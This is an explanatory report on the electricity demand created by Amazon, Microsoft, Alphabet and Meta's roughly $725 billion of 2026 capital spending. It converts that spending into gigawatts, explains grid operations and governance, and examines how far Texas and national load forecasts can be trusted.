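# Power grid strain from the $725 billion AI data-center buildout of 2026

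## What is the $725 billion, and what must a grid do to serve it?

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta own many of the world's largest data centers, the buildings full of computer chips that store data, run online services, and train and operate artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Companies of this size are usually called hyperscalers. In the spring of 2026 the four expected their combined capital spending for the year to reach as much as $725 billion, mostly for AI. Capital spending is money for long-lived assets such as buildings, chips, networking and power equipment. Data centers need electricity day and night, and in May 2026 the press reported that the buildout was growing faster than the power supply.

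One of those reports, an article in the environmental news site The Cool Down, made the claim about the grid, the network of power plants and wires that delivers electricity. The article gives no figures for electricity demand or supply, and a dollar sum alone can't show whether demand is outrunning supply. But the claim starts from that sum, which is also the easiest part of the story to check.

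### Where the number comes from

The $725 billion is the Financial Times's total of the 2026 capital spending plans that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta announced with their first-quarter earnings. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports this total as a 77% rise from $410 billion in 2025. Amazon accounts for about $200 billion, Microsoft and Alphabet for $190 billion each, and Meta for $145 billion.

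Two of those four numbers are the tops of ranges. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Transcript* (2026), chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi gives a range of $180–190 billion. Meta (2026) gave $125–145 billion in its April 29 earnings release. Amazon announced a single figure in February, and Fortune (2026) still reported it at the end of April. So $725 billion is the most the companies said they would spend. Using the bottoms of both ranges, the total is $695 billion, about 70% more than in 2025.

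Microsoft's figure of roughly $190 billion covers the same twelve months as the others, even though the company's fiscal year runs from July to June. Chief financial officer Amy Hood said on the April 29 earnings call that the figure was for calendar year 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

The 2025 figure is less certain. *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (Axios, February 2026) cites a Bloomberg count that put the same four companies' 2025 spending at $359 billion, not $410 billion. Spending of $725 billion would be about double Bloomberg's figure. The two counts may both be right, since capital spending can be measured in more than one way, but a growth rate means little when its start and end figures come from different counts.

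Part of the increase also comes from higher prices for parts. Hood attributed about $25 billion of Microsoft's $190 billion to higher component prices. Meta raised both ends of its range by $10 billion, citing mainly component prices and, to a lesser extent, extra data-center costs for future years. A memory chip doesn't draw more power when its price rises, so this part of the spending adds no load to the grid.

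### What the money buys

The $725 billion is mostly spending on machines. Goldman (2026) describes the purchases in *Big Tech will spend nearly $700 billion on AI this year*. A single graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI calculation, can cost up to $40,000. An eight-GPU server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a cluster for a large AI data center, with thousands to hundreds of thousands of GPUs, can cost billions. The companies also buy the switches and cables that let the chips work together, and the buildings that house and power them.

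Microsoft spent about two thirds of its capital budget for January to March on short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs. Alphabet put about 60% of its spending on technical infrastructure that quarter into servers and the other 40% into data centers and networking equipment. These proportions matter to anyone building power plants because Alphabet gives servers and networking equipment a useful life of about six years, while a power line or a gas plant lasts for decades and must still be paid for after the chips have been replaced several times.

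In some respects, the $725 billion overstates new demand on the American grid. Amazon's share also covers robots and satellites. In the third quarter of 2026, its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending, or about 65%. *The data center era that's reshaping America* (VandeHei, 2026) adds the software and cloud company Oracle, for a total of five companies, and puts their combined spending above $750 billion, with roughly 75% of it for AI infrastructure. Some of the building is also outside the United States. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mentioned new data-center investments on four continents in a single quarter.

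In other respects the sum is too small. It leaves out Oracle, every smaller builder, and much of what the four companies rent, even though a rented data center uses as much electricity as an owned one. Meta, for instance, owns only 20% of two large projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. It will pay its share of the construction and then lease the buildings, starting in 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana.

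A small part of the money goes toward supplying power. In April, Alphabet raised its spending range by $5 billion to include costs related to its purchase of Intersect, which develops energy and data-center projects.

### How the total has moved since

At the end of October, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of the four companies' spending, put their plans for the year at $720–740 billion. In the table below, the April column comes from the earnings announcements described above, and the other two columns come from Fitzgerald.

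| Company | April 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $180–190 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $190 billion | $175 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $125–145 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $695–725 billion | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft's forecast for capital spending has fallen by $20 billion, mostly because of an accounting change. In July, Microsoft (2026) began to assume that its data centers and offices last 25 years instead of 15. Under US accounting rules, a lease that covers most of a building's useful life is treated as something close to a purchase (a finance lease), and Microsoft includes it in capital spending. A lease that covers less of the building's life is treated as rent (an operating lease), which Microsoft leaves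 out. A 15-year lease covers the whole life of a 15-year building but only 60% of the life of a 25-year one. The new assumption therefore moved future leases out of the total and lowered the forecast from about $190 billion to about $175 billion. Hood told investors that the underlying investment plans had not changed. The other $5 billion does reflect a real change. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Hood lowered the forecast to about $170 billion in October after delays in capacity that Microsoft was expecting from other companies.

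With the $15 billion of reclassified leases added back, the October range becomes $735–755 billion. By the April definition, the plans grew by $30–40 billion over six months, although the published totals look almost flat.

By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies had spent a little over $515 billion of the planned $725 billion by the end of September. That includes more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Alphabet would have to spend $63–73 billion in the last three months of the year to reach its own range, up from $51.4 billion in the previous three. Meta would have to spend $49–59 billion, up from $34.9 billion. Both could fall short without canceling any projects.

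The companies have indicated the direction of their 2027 spending but given no figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Microsoft expects growth in the fiscal year that runs to June 2027. Alphabet has said since April that its spending will increase significantly. In a June presentation, Alphabet (2026) described its 2026 spending as double the 2025 level and six times the 2022 level. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely, though this is one observer's extrapolation. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan", but cash is getting scarcer across the group. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, was $62 billion over the twelve months to September, down 70% from a year earlier.

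### Power, energy and the need for balance

People in the industry describe a data center's size by its power capacity, the rate at which it can use electricity. In April, Nadella reported that Microsoft had "added another gigawatt of capacity" in three months. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Energy is power multiplied by time. A data center that draws 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). A factory that draws 2 GW for half of those hours and shuts down for the rest uses the same energy, but it needs twice as much generating and transmission capacity because equipment has to be big enough for the highest rate of use. Annual energy figures don't show this difference. Data centers draw power more steadily than most customers, which makes good use of the equipment but leaves few hours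 of low demand.

The wires of a power grid do not store electricity. Batteries and hydroelectric reservoirs can hold energy in another form, but at every instant the power flowing into the grid must equal the power flowing out, including what the wires lose as heat. American generators spin in step to produce current that alternates at 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz. If demand jumps and supply does not, the extra energy comes from the motion of the spinning machines, so they slow down and the frequency drops. Within seconds, automatic controls open valves at some power plants to increase output, and batteries discharge. Over the following minutes, grid operators call on reserve plants. If this is not enough and the frequency falls toward 59 hertz, automatic switches cut power to whole neighborhoods to save the rest of the system. If demand suddenly drops, the machines speed up and power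 plants must quickly reduce their output.

Two networks of wires connect power plants to customers. Transmission lines carry bulk power over long distances at very high voltage, and distribution lines carry it at lower voltage along streets and into buildings. High voltage reduces the power lost as heat. Power is voltage times current, and the heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current, so raising the voltage tenfold delivers the same power with a tenth of the current and a hundredth of the loss. Transformers at sites called substations change one voltage into another. Houses connect to the distribution network, but a data center of several hundred megawatts usually needs its own substation on the transmission network, and often new or stronger lines leading to it.

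Planners size the whole system for peak demand, the highest rate of use in a season or a year, typically on a very hot afternoon or a very cold morning. They also want something to spare, since power plants break down and weather forecasts go wrong. The reserve margin is the capacity above expected peak demand, as a percentage of that peak:

reserve margin = (capacity − peak demand) ÷ peak demand

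A region with a peak demand of 100 GW and 115 GW of capacity has a margin of 15%. If it connects 5 GW of data centers that run at all hours and builds no new capacity, the peak rises to 105 GW and the margin falls to about 9.5%. Spare capacity shrinks from 15 GW to 10 GW, so a 5% increase in demand uses up a third of it. The calculation also depends on what counts as capacity, because a solar farm produces nothing before dawn on a winter morning and a gas plant can freeze. Planners therefore discount each source according to how reliably it performs when the grid is most at risk, and call the result accredited capacity.

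Spare generating capacity helps only if power lines can carry the electricity to where it is needed. The mainland United States has three largely separate grids, one in the east, one in the west and one covering most of Texas. The links between them can carry only limited power, and each grid has bottlenecks of its own. Northern Virginia could therefore run short even when the country as a whole has capacity to spare.

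### Who runs the grid

No single body is in charge of the grid. For example, a hyperscaler that wants 500 MW for a new site in northern Virginia, the densest cluster of data centers in the world, would apply to the local utility. The utility owns the wires, connects customers and bills them. Its engineers work out which lines and substations the site needs. In some states, including many in the Southeast, the utility also owns most of the power plants. In others, independent companies own the plants and compete to sell their output.

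The utility is a member of PJM, the largest US grid operator, which serves more than 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. A grid operator decides minute by minute which plants run, manages the market in which they sell power, and plans transmission for the region, but it doesn't own the plants or the wires. PJM also forecasts peak demand and holds capacity auctions, in which suppliers compete for payments to be available in a future year. The new 500 MW goes into that forecast, so it affects what customers pay in states far from Virginia. ERCOT is the grid operator for most of Texas. In regions without a grid operator, utilities balance supply and demand themselves.

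State regulators set the prices that utilities charge households and businesses, including data centers, and decide which investments utilities may recover from customers. In many states, they or another state agency also approve sites for power plants and lines. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and the wholesale markets where power companies trade with one another, so PJM needs its approval to change its market rules. ERCOT's market is mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction because its grid lies within Texas.

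The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, writes the technical standards that keep the grid stable and publishes regular assessments of whether each region has enough supply. The standards become binding when FERC approves them, including in Texas. But neither NERC nor FERC can use them to order anyone to build a power plant. Even when NERC warns of a shortage years ahead, utilities, investors and states decide whether to build.

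### Three kinds of strain

"Outrunning the grid" can mean that there are too few connections. A finished data center may have to wait for a substation, a transformer or a transmission line even if the region has plenty of generation. This delay is a local problem, and existing customers may never notice it, since a data center puts no load on the grid until it is connected.

A shortage of generating capacity is a regional problem that occurs at peak demand. Even when the data centers are connected to the grid, the region's plants and imports may not cover everyone's demand with a safe margin on the worst days of the year. Annual totals in terawatt-hours are a poor test for this shortage because supply can still be ample in most other hours. More substations would make the shortage worse by letting more demand onto the system.

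A grid with ample wires and a healthy reserve margin can still become unstable in seconds or less. If a large group of data centers reacts to a brief voltage dip by switching to backup power all at once, the grid loses their demand faster than power plants can adjust. Extra generating capacity does not prevent this. Prevention depends on how the data centers' own equipment responds to the disturbance and on whether grid operators know about that response beforehand.

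## How much electricity does the spending call for?

A short calculation turns the spending into power. Take the share of the $725 billion that goes to AI, about 75% by one common estimate, and divide it by the cost of building one gigawatt of AI data center:

$725 billion × 75% ÷ $40–60 billion per GW ≈ 9–14 GW

The AI share comes to about $544 billion. Both inputs are uncertain, and some published costs per gigawatt are as low as $30 billion, which would raise the estimate to 18 GW. Published costs vary partly because sources disagree about prices and partly because they measure the gigawatt at different points in the building.

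### How much of the money is for AI

The estimate that 75% of the spending goes to AI predates the $725 billion total. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025), a blog post from a society of communications engineers, gives it alongside a forecast of just over $600 billion for the four companies and Oracle. That gives $450 billion for AI servers, buildings and equipment rather than traditional cloud computing. In February, *Hyperscaler Capex 2026*, by the credit analysts Chalfin and Pugh (2026), raised the five-company forecast to about $750 billion, but VandeHei still put the AI share at roughly 75% in August. The 75% is probably a rule of thumb, since it stayed the same while the total grew by a quarter.

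The other 25% of the spending also adds some load, because ordinary cloud servers use electricity too. Only purchases such as Amazon's robots and satellites have little to do with data centers, so counting just 75% of the spending may underestimate the load on the grid.

### How a site's demand is made up

AI chips account for only about half of a site's power capacity. The servers around them also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking gear, and the building needs cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the documentation for a research institute's database of AI data centers, sets out the steps from chip to site. When the exact server is unknown, they reduce to two lines:

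IT power = number of chips × power per chip × 1.74

site power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power capacity of all the computing equipment. Multiplying the AI chips' rated power by 1.74 accounts for the rest of that equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators unless it has better evidence. At a hyperscaler, a chip rated at 1,000 watts therefore needs 1,740 watts of IT power and almost 2,100 watts of site power, so a 1 GW site has room for about 480,000 of them.

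The peak ratio is higher than the yearly average because cooling uses the most power on hot afternoons, when many grids are also under the most stress. Google's average PUE in 2025 was 1.09. AI facilities averaged 1.14 in 2023, compared with 1.43 for all US data centers, according to Berkeley Lab figures cited by Epoch AI. On a November investor call, Alphabet (2026) reported that Google's data centers used 83% less overhead energy than the industry average. Even if Google eliminated all its remaining overhead, its data centers would use only about 8% less electricity.

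More efficient chips don't reduce the power demand that a given budget creates. Alphabet's newest chips do up to twice as much computing per watt as the previous generation. But Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed over time, so a billion dollars of either generation draws roughly the same power, and the newer chips do more computing with it. The International Energy Agency estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Worldwide electricity use at AI-focused data centers still rose 50% in 2025.

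### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI currently estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion going to servers and networks and $12 billion to the building, land and utility works. The cost per gigawatt of site power is lower, typically about $30 billion, because part of that power runs cooling instead of servers.

A year earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave $44 billion per gigawatt. The drop to $38 billion mostly reflects a change of unit, not a fall in prices. The older figure was per gigawatt of server power, which leaves out other IT equipment. Epoch AI allows 14% for that equipment, so $44 billion per gigawatt of server power equals $38.6 billion per gigawatt of total IT power. The cost per gigawatt of site power was about $30 billion in both versions. The same data center can therefore cost $44 billion,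 $38 billion or $30 billion per gigawatt, and only the $30 billion figure is based on the power the grid has to deliver.

Other estimates are higher. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com article, reports that the brokerage Bernstein estimated about $35 billion per gigawatt in late 2025, while Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had estimated $50–60 billion. Bernstein based its estimate on the cost of a single rack, a cabinet of 72 Nvidia GPUs, with $3.4 million for hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. Bernstein said Nvidia's figure was higher probably because Nvidia was looking ahead to later, more expensive chips. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to quote a large number, since much of that cost is its own potential revenue.

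The later chips have proved more expensive. According to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, the server manufacturer Foxconn expects a site with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt. A one-gigawatt site would hold up to 3,557 racks at roughly $9.1 million each, or about $32 billion in total, which leaves about $15 billion for everything else.

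The table shows how far the answer moves. Each cell gives the gigawatts that $725 billion buys.

| Cost per GW | 60% for AI | 75% for AI | 90% for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 15 | 18 | 22 |
| $40 billion | 11 | 14 | 16 |
| $50 billion | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| $60 billion | 7 | 9 | 11 |

The size of the budget matters much less. With $695 billion, the bottom of the April range, every cell would be 4% lower.

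For 2026 purchases, $30 billion per gigawatt is probably too low because it leaves out the jump in memory prices that Microsoft and Meta described to investors, and the higher price of the newest racks. Nvidia's $60 billion is probably too high because companies were still installing the previous generation in 2026. A cost of $35–50 billion seems the most reasonable, which gives 11–16 GW.

### Chips and buildings

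Alphabet's accounts show the two halves of the purchase separately. On its third-quarter call, which Fitzgerald quotes, the company put about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment and 35% into data centers. The parts of a data center last anywhere from seven to 40 years, against six for the servers. (The 60% that Alphabet reported for the first quarter covered servers alone, so the two percentages don't show a shift toward chips.)

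These proportions are close to Epoch AI's model of a finished site, in which computing equipment makes up 68% of the cost. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the quarter, nearly all of it on technical infrastructure. At Epoch AI's prices, the 65% would pay for servers with about 1.3 GW of IT power, and the 35% would pay for buildings with room for about 1.5 GW. Alphabet designs many of its own chips and may pay less for them than Epoch AI assumes, in which case the 1.3 GW estimate is too low.

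Spending on servers adds to electricity demand sooner than spending on buildings. Epoch AI assumes that chips go into service about one quarter after their sale. A building adds almost nothing to demand until it has servers in it, and the large sites in Epoch AI's 2025 survey took between 1 and 3.6 years to reach 1 GW after construction began. Most of the servers Alphabet bought in the third quarter therefore went into buildings that it or a landlord had paid for earlier.

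Some of Alphabet's chips are not counted in its capital spending. The company now sells complete AI computing systems to other firms and holds the unsold ones as inventory. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that inventory rose from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, an increase Alphabet linked to these sales. The systems will use electricity outside Alphabet's buildings, and their cost will appear in the buyers' budgets.

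### From gigawatts to terawatt-hours

Even a full data center rarely runs at its maximum. Servers wait for work or data, and some are down for repairs. At an average of 80% of site capacity, 10 GW would use

10 GW × 8,760 hours × 80% ≈ 70 TWh a year

and the 9–14 GW from the opening calculation would use roughly 65–95 TWh.

The 80% figure is on the high side. In a cost model of a data center with 1 GW of IT capacity, Epoch AI assumes that the computing equipment runs at 71% of capacity, the average of four published estimates, and that the average PUE is 1.14. Such a site would use 7.1 TWh a year. It would need a grid connection of about 1.2 GW to cover its peak, so its average draw would be about 67% of the connection's capacity. At that rate, 10 GW of site capacity would use 59 TWh a year.

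Owners have little reason to let chips idle to save power. At the model's electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power bill is about $590 million a year, or 7% of the site's annual cost of $8.5 billion. But how hard the chips actually work is still very uncertain. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) found that assuming higher idle power and utilization for AI servers added 20% to its estimate of national data-center electricity use in 2030, far more than assuming higher chip shipments did.

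Reports about a single site can also give three different power figures, all of them correct. Contracted power is the most that the utility has agreed to deliver. Nameplate capacity is the combined rating of the equipment in the building, or of all the equipment it has room for. Actual demand is what the meter records. A site with a 500 MW contract might have room for 400 MW of equipment and draw only 150 MW with its halls half full. The International Energy Agency notes that data centers fill up with servers gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) adds that new sites take several years to ramp up and that their actual peak is typically well below the stated maximum.

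Outsiders often can't determine even a data center's power capacity precisely. Epoch AI had six estimates of the capacity of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, drawn from company reports, chip counts and satellite images of the cooling equipment. The estimates ranged from 139 MW to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

### Why this is not the grid's new load in 2026

One year's spending can buy 9–14 GW of capacity, which differs from the demand that American grids gained in 2026, partly because of timing. If servers come into use a quarter after a company pays for them, those that came into use in 2026 were paid for between October 2025 and September 2026. Alphabet's capital spending over those twelve months was about $160 billion, according to the quarterly figures in Rijo, compared with the $195–205 billion it planned for calendar year 2026. A one-quarter delay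 therefore lowers the estimate for Alphabet by about a fifth, and the delay for buildings is longer.

Replacing old servers also lowers the estimate, but not by much yet. When a new server replaces an old one, only the difference in their power use adds load. Servers with a six-year life that are due for replacement in 2026 were bought around 2020, when the companies were buying far less. The effect will be much larger in the early 2030s, when today's purchases wear out.

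Sites abroad draw on other countries' grids. The companies don't report how much of their capital spending goes abroad. If a fifth did, the American part of the 9–14 GW would be 7–11 GW.

Leasing has the opposite effect, because a company that rents the building and buys only the servers spends $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power instead of $38 billion, at Epoch AI's prices. If all $544 billion went into servers for rented buildings, it would fill about 21 GW of IT capacity. Alphabet's chief financial officer has said it mostly builds its own data centers but also leases some. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* notes that some companies include finance leases in capital spending, so estimates based on their spending understate capacity by less.

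The asset manager PIMCO counts $822 billion of hyperscaler commitments for future leases that are not yet on the companies' balance sheets, up from $675 billion at the end of February 2026. The new total exceeds the year's capital spending, although the payments are spread over many years.

### What data centers use now

The largest figure for current use comes from 451 Research, a unit of the data company S&P Global. *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (S&P Global, 2026) puts the grid power supplied to US data centers in 2025 at 64.4 GW, 25% more than a year earlier and nearly three times the 2020 level. In June 2025 the same analysts had expected 58 GW. The figure covers cooling and lighting as well as computing at hyperscale, leased and cryptocurrency-mining sites, but excludes electricity that data centers generate themselves.

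The 64.4 GW figure can't be the average draw of US data centers. That would come to 564 TWh a year, about 13% of the country's electricity, while the International Energy Agency estimates that all the world's data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 GW. *Powering Intelligence*, an EPRI study by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, puts the US total at 177–192 TWh in 2024, or 4–5% of US electricity.

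The most likely explanation is that S&P Global's number is close to a measure of capacity, the power that the grid has to be ready to deliver. A separate count by S&P Global (2026) put US data-center capacity at almost the same figure, 62.2 GW, in March 2026. EPRI's numbers also fit this explanation. Blanford and colleagues estimate that US data centers had 35–44 GW of nominal IT capacity in 2024, or 50–63 GW of site capacity at the national average PUE of 1.43. S&P Global's figure for 2024, before the 25% rise, works out to about 52 GW, which is within that range.

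So the two organizations roughly agree on how much equipment there is. The gap between 64.4 GW and the energy estimates is large because much of that equipment is idle or not yet installed at any given time. EPRI (2026), in a slide on the same study, puts the 2024 average at 21–22 GW. Even with cooling included, that is only about half of the nominal IT capacity, well below the rates that the models above assume for new AI sites. EPRI's total also covers small and older data centers, so it doesn't show that AI sites run at half capacity, but it is a reason to be careful with the 80% rate.

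Berkeley Lab instead starts from shipments of servers and other equipment, then models how much power each device and its cooling use. Marshall (2026), in *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, puts data centers' current share of US electricity use at roughly 4.5%, in the middle of EPRI's range. The country uses somewhat more than 4,000 TWh a year, so 4.5% is more than 180 TWh.

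AI still uses the smaller share of data-center electricity. EPRI puts that share at 15–25%, which would be 27–48 TWh of the 2024 total, or an average of 3–5.5 GW. RTO Insider's *EPRI, Epoch AI Estimate Power Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a joint estimate of 5 GW for US AI demand in 2025. The 2026 spending is large relative to that demand. Ten gigawatts of new AI sites would use 59–70 TWh a year, more than all US AI computing used in 2024.

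IEA's *Energy demand from AI* puts global data-center electricity use at 415 TWh in 2024. Use rose by 70 TWh in 2025, to 485 TWh. At 80% utilization, 10 GW of new sites would eventually need about 70 TWh a year, as much as that worldwide increase but less than 2% of all US electricity.

The load is uneven across the country. 451 Research forecast that data-center demand in 2026 would rise 27.7% in Virginia, to 16.6 GW, and 35.9% in Texas, to 13.5 GW. Together, the two states would add about 7 GW in a year, by S&P Global's capacity-like measure. Indiana's demand was set to more than double, but only to 1.6 GW. Data centers already use more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity, according to EPRI.

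## How far can the demand forecasts be trusted?

Grid operators have recently forecast summer demand quite accurately months ahead, but published forecasts of Texas's peak demand in 2030 range from 120 GW to 320 GW. Most of the difference comes from large customers, mainly data centers, that have requested power but may never use it.

### From a request to a forecast

Utilities forecast ordinary demand from population, the economy, weather and past use. This method works poorly for data centers. One campus can use as much power as a city, and Wilson and Meyer note in *Forecasting for Large Loads* (2025) that planners have little historical data on such customers. Utilities therefore start with a list of projects that have requested power and track each one toward completion.

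A developer gets a project on the list by sending an inquiry that names a site, a number of megawatts and a date. An inquiry costs little, so a developer that wants one campus may request power in several places and build wherever it can connect first. Each utility sees only the request it receives and may count the whole campus in its forecast. Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026), in *Review of NERC’s 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, cite this double counting as one reason forecasts run high.

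Next, engineers study whether the grid can serve the site and what new equipment that would require. A developer that still wants the connection then signs a contract and puts up money. ERCOT (2026) lists the evidence it may ask for in its current check of Texas projects, including a deed or lease, purchase orders for equipment with long delivery times, binding contracts with builders and proof of who will use the power. At first, developers had to give only a signed declaration for several of these. Construction is stronger evidence than any document, but the utility should already have begun its own work by the time construction starts.

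The forecaster then discounts the list for projects that developers will cancel or open late, and for capacity that customers will reserve but not use. The last discount can be large. *Predicting the Unpredictable*, a study by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues at the consultancy DNV and ERCOT, uses meter data from 54 Texas data centers. On average, the sites drew 20% of their approved capacity in their first 1,000 days, rising to 30% by 2,000 days. The study also covers cryptocurrency mines, many of which shut down when the grid is short of power, so the rate for AI sites is probably higher. The models in the previous section put it at 67–80% for a full site.

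Suppose a utility has 100 GW of requests and wants to know how much they will add to the peak five years from now.

| Step | Share kept | GW left |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received | | 100 |
| Projects with the required studies and technical data | 41% | 41 |
| Projects with a signed contract and a deposit | 50% | 21 |
| Projects that survive to completion | 75% | 15 |
| Projects that open on time | 80% | 12 |
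| Power drawn at the peak hour | 30% | 4 |

The 41% matches the Texas queue in July 2026, and the 30% comes from the Texas meter data. The other three shares are assumptions for illustration. The same 100 GW of requests adds 16 GW if 70% of the studied projects sign contracts, 90% of those survive, 90% of the survivors open on time, and the sites draw 70% of their capacity at the peak. Both sets of assumptions are plausible, but the second gives a result four times as large as the first.

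Errors of this kind don't cancel out when forecasters add up the forecasts of many utilities, because they all depend on demand for AI. If that demand is weaker than expected, projects will fail everywhere at once, and if it booms, every utility that heavily discounted its forecast will be short of capacity.

### Texas: 474 GW of requests and a 91 GW peak

The Texas queue has grown much faster than Texas demand. *Large Load Update* (Henry) reports that ERCOT was studying just under 72 GW of large loads in late 2024 and more than 200 GW eleven months later. By August 2026 the queue held more than 1,800 projects and 474 GW, according to *深度｜16万亿砸向AIDC* (陆 and 吕, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Data centers made up about 90% of the queue. The total is more than five times Texas's record demand.

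Most of these projects are at an early stage. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* breaks down April's total of 445.8 GW. Developers of 321 GW had not yet submitted any studies to ERCOT. Another 93.7 GW was under review, 22 GW had met the requirements that follow the review, and 3.2 GW had permission to start but was not yet running. Large loads in operation made up 5.9 GW, or 1.3% of the total.

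In the summer ERCOT began to sort the queue through a process called Batch Zero, a joint study of projects of 75 MW or more. Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*, a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive to state legislators, gives the first results. Projects with 274 GW had no qualifying study. ERCOT removed another 20 GW because the developers had sent no model of how their equipment would behave on the grid. About 205 GW remained eligible, although ERCOT (2026) had expected only 100 GW or somewhat more to qualify. (The categories add up to 498 GW in 688 projects, so ERCOT and Yicai evidently count projects in different ways.)

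The 205 GW is still more than twice the record peak. Only 65 GW of it clearly qualified as "base load", which ERCOT uses here to mean mature projects that have finished their studies. ERCOT had not yet classified another 25 GW, and the joint study will determine how much of the remaining 114 GW the grid can serve.

A signed contract is better evidence of demand than a place in the queue, but it doesn't establish when the new load will arrive. The utility AEP Texas alone has contracts for 41 GW of new load through 2030, almost half the state's record peak demand. The company cautions that the timing depends on whether resources are available.

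ERCOT's long-term forecast discounts requests for power too little. A 2025 state law requires ERCOT to include the large loads that utilities report. Some of these loads are backed by contracts, and others by "officer letters", in which a utility executive vouches for a customer that has not signed a contract. The Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026) identifies both the contracts and the letters as sources of uncertainty. The table, from ERCOT's *CEO Update* (2026), shows the peak forecast with and without the reported loads.

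| Year | Without reported loads | With reported loads |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 98 GW | 112 GW |
| 2027 | 101 GW | 153 GW |
| 2028 | 102 GW | 221 GW |
| 2030 | 107 GW | 320 GW |
| 2032 | 111 GW | 368 GW |

The right-hand column shows the Texas peak growing by about 40 GW between 2026 and 2027, nearly half the grid's record peak demand. On the day the forecast came out, ERCOT (2026) described it in a news release as "not a prediction of what will be built", and Vegas said it exceeded expected growth.

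ERCOT gave regulators two forecasts of its summer 2026 peak on the same day. The law required it to issue the 112 GW forecast, but its staff expected a peak of 90.5–98 GW, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. Later coverage mistakenly described the lower range as a cut from 112 GW. In June ERCOT settled on about 92.2 GW, according to the Washington Examiner's *Texas grid operators project confidence despite expectation to break energy demand records* (2026).

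Demand actually peaked at 91,134 MW on July 22, according to preliminary figures from ERCOT (2026). That beat the previous record of 85,508 MW, set in August 2023, and was still the record on September 8, according to *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (DiGangi, 2026). The June forecast was about 1% too high, and the legally required forecast was 23% too high. One summer is a small sample, but the weather could have moved the peak by several gigawatts, far too little to explain the 21 GW error in the legally required forecast, which was published three months ahead.

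In May, two months before that peak, ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) gave state regulators two ways to correct the forecast. One was to measure what share of the data centers due to start by March 2026 had started, and to discount future requests at that rate. The other was to count the loads that qualify in Batch Zero. In June the regulators chose Batch Zero and told ERCOT to use the base-load figure. This ties the forecast to real projects, but the forecast may still be too high. Adding all 65 GW of base load to the 111 GW in the table would give 176 GW for 2032, a total that includes no discount for partial use and might count some load twice.

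ERCOT planned to finish the new forecast in August, but the governor ordered an audit of data-center projects that delayed it. ERCOT sent utilities provisional classifications on September 3 and is due to report on the audit on December 10. Other forecasts are far lower than 368 GW. DiGangi cites a forecast of 120 GW in 2030 from the consultancy Ascend Analytics and an ERCOT projection of 154 GW in 2035.

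### The national forecasts

NERC bases its annual long-term assessment on forecasts from utilities and grid operators across North America. The *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, released in January 2026, uses forecasts that NERC gathered in mid-2025. It projects that summer peak demand will grow by 224 GW over ten years, or 24% of the 2025 peak. The previous edition projected growth of 132 GW. Winter demand is projected to grow more than summer demand, by about 246 GW. New data centers account for most of the increase.

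The consulting firm Grid Strategies compiles a separate US total, mainly from forecasts that planners file with FERC. Its report *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) puts growth in peak demand at 166 GW between 2025 and 2030. The equivalent five-year forecast was 24 GW in 2022, 38 GW in 2023 and 64 GW in 2024. About 90 GW of the 166 GW comes from data centers, 30 GW from factories, 10 GW from oil, gas and mining, and the rest from other uses such as electric cars and heating.

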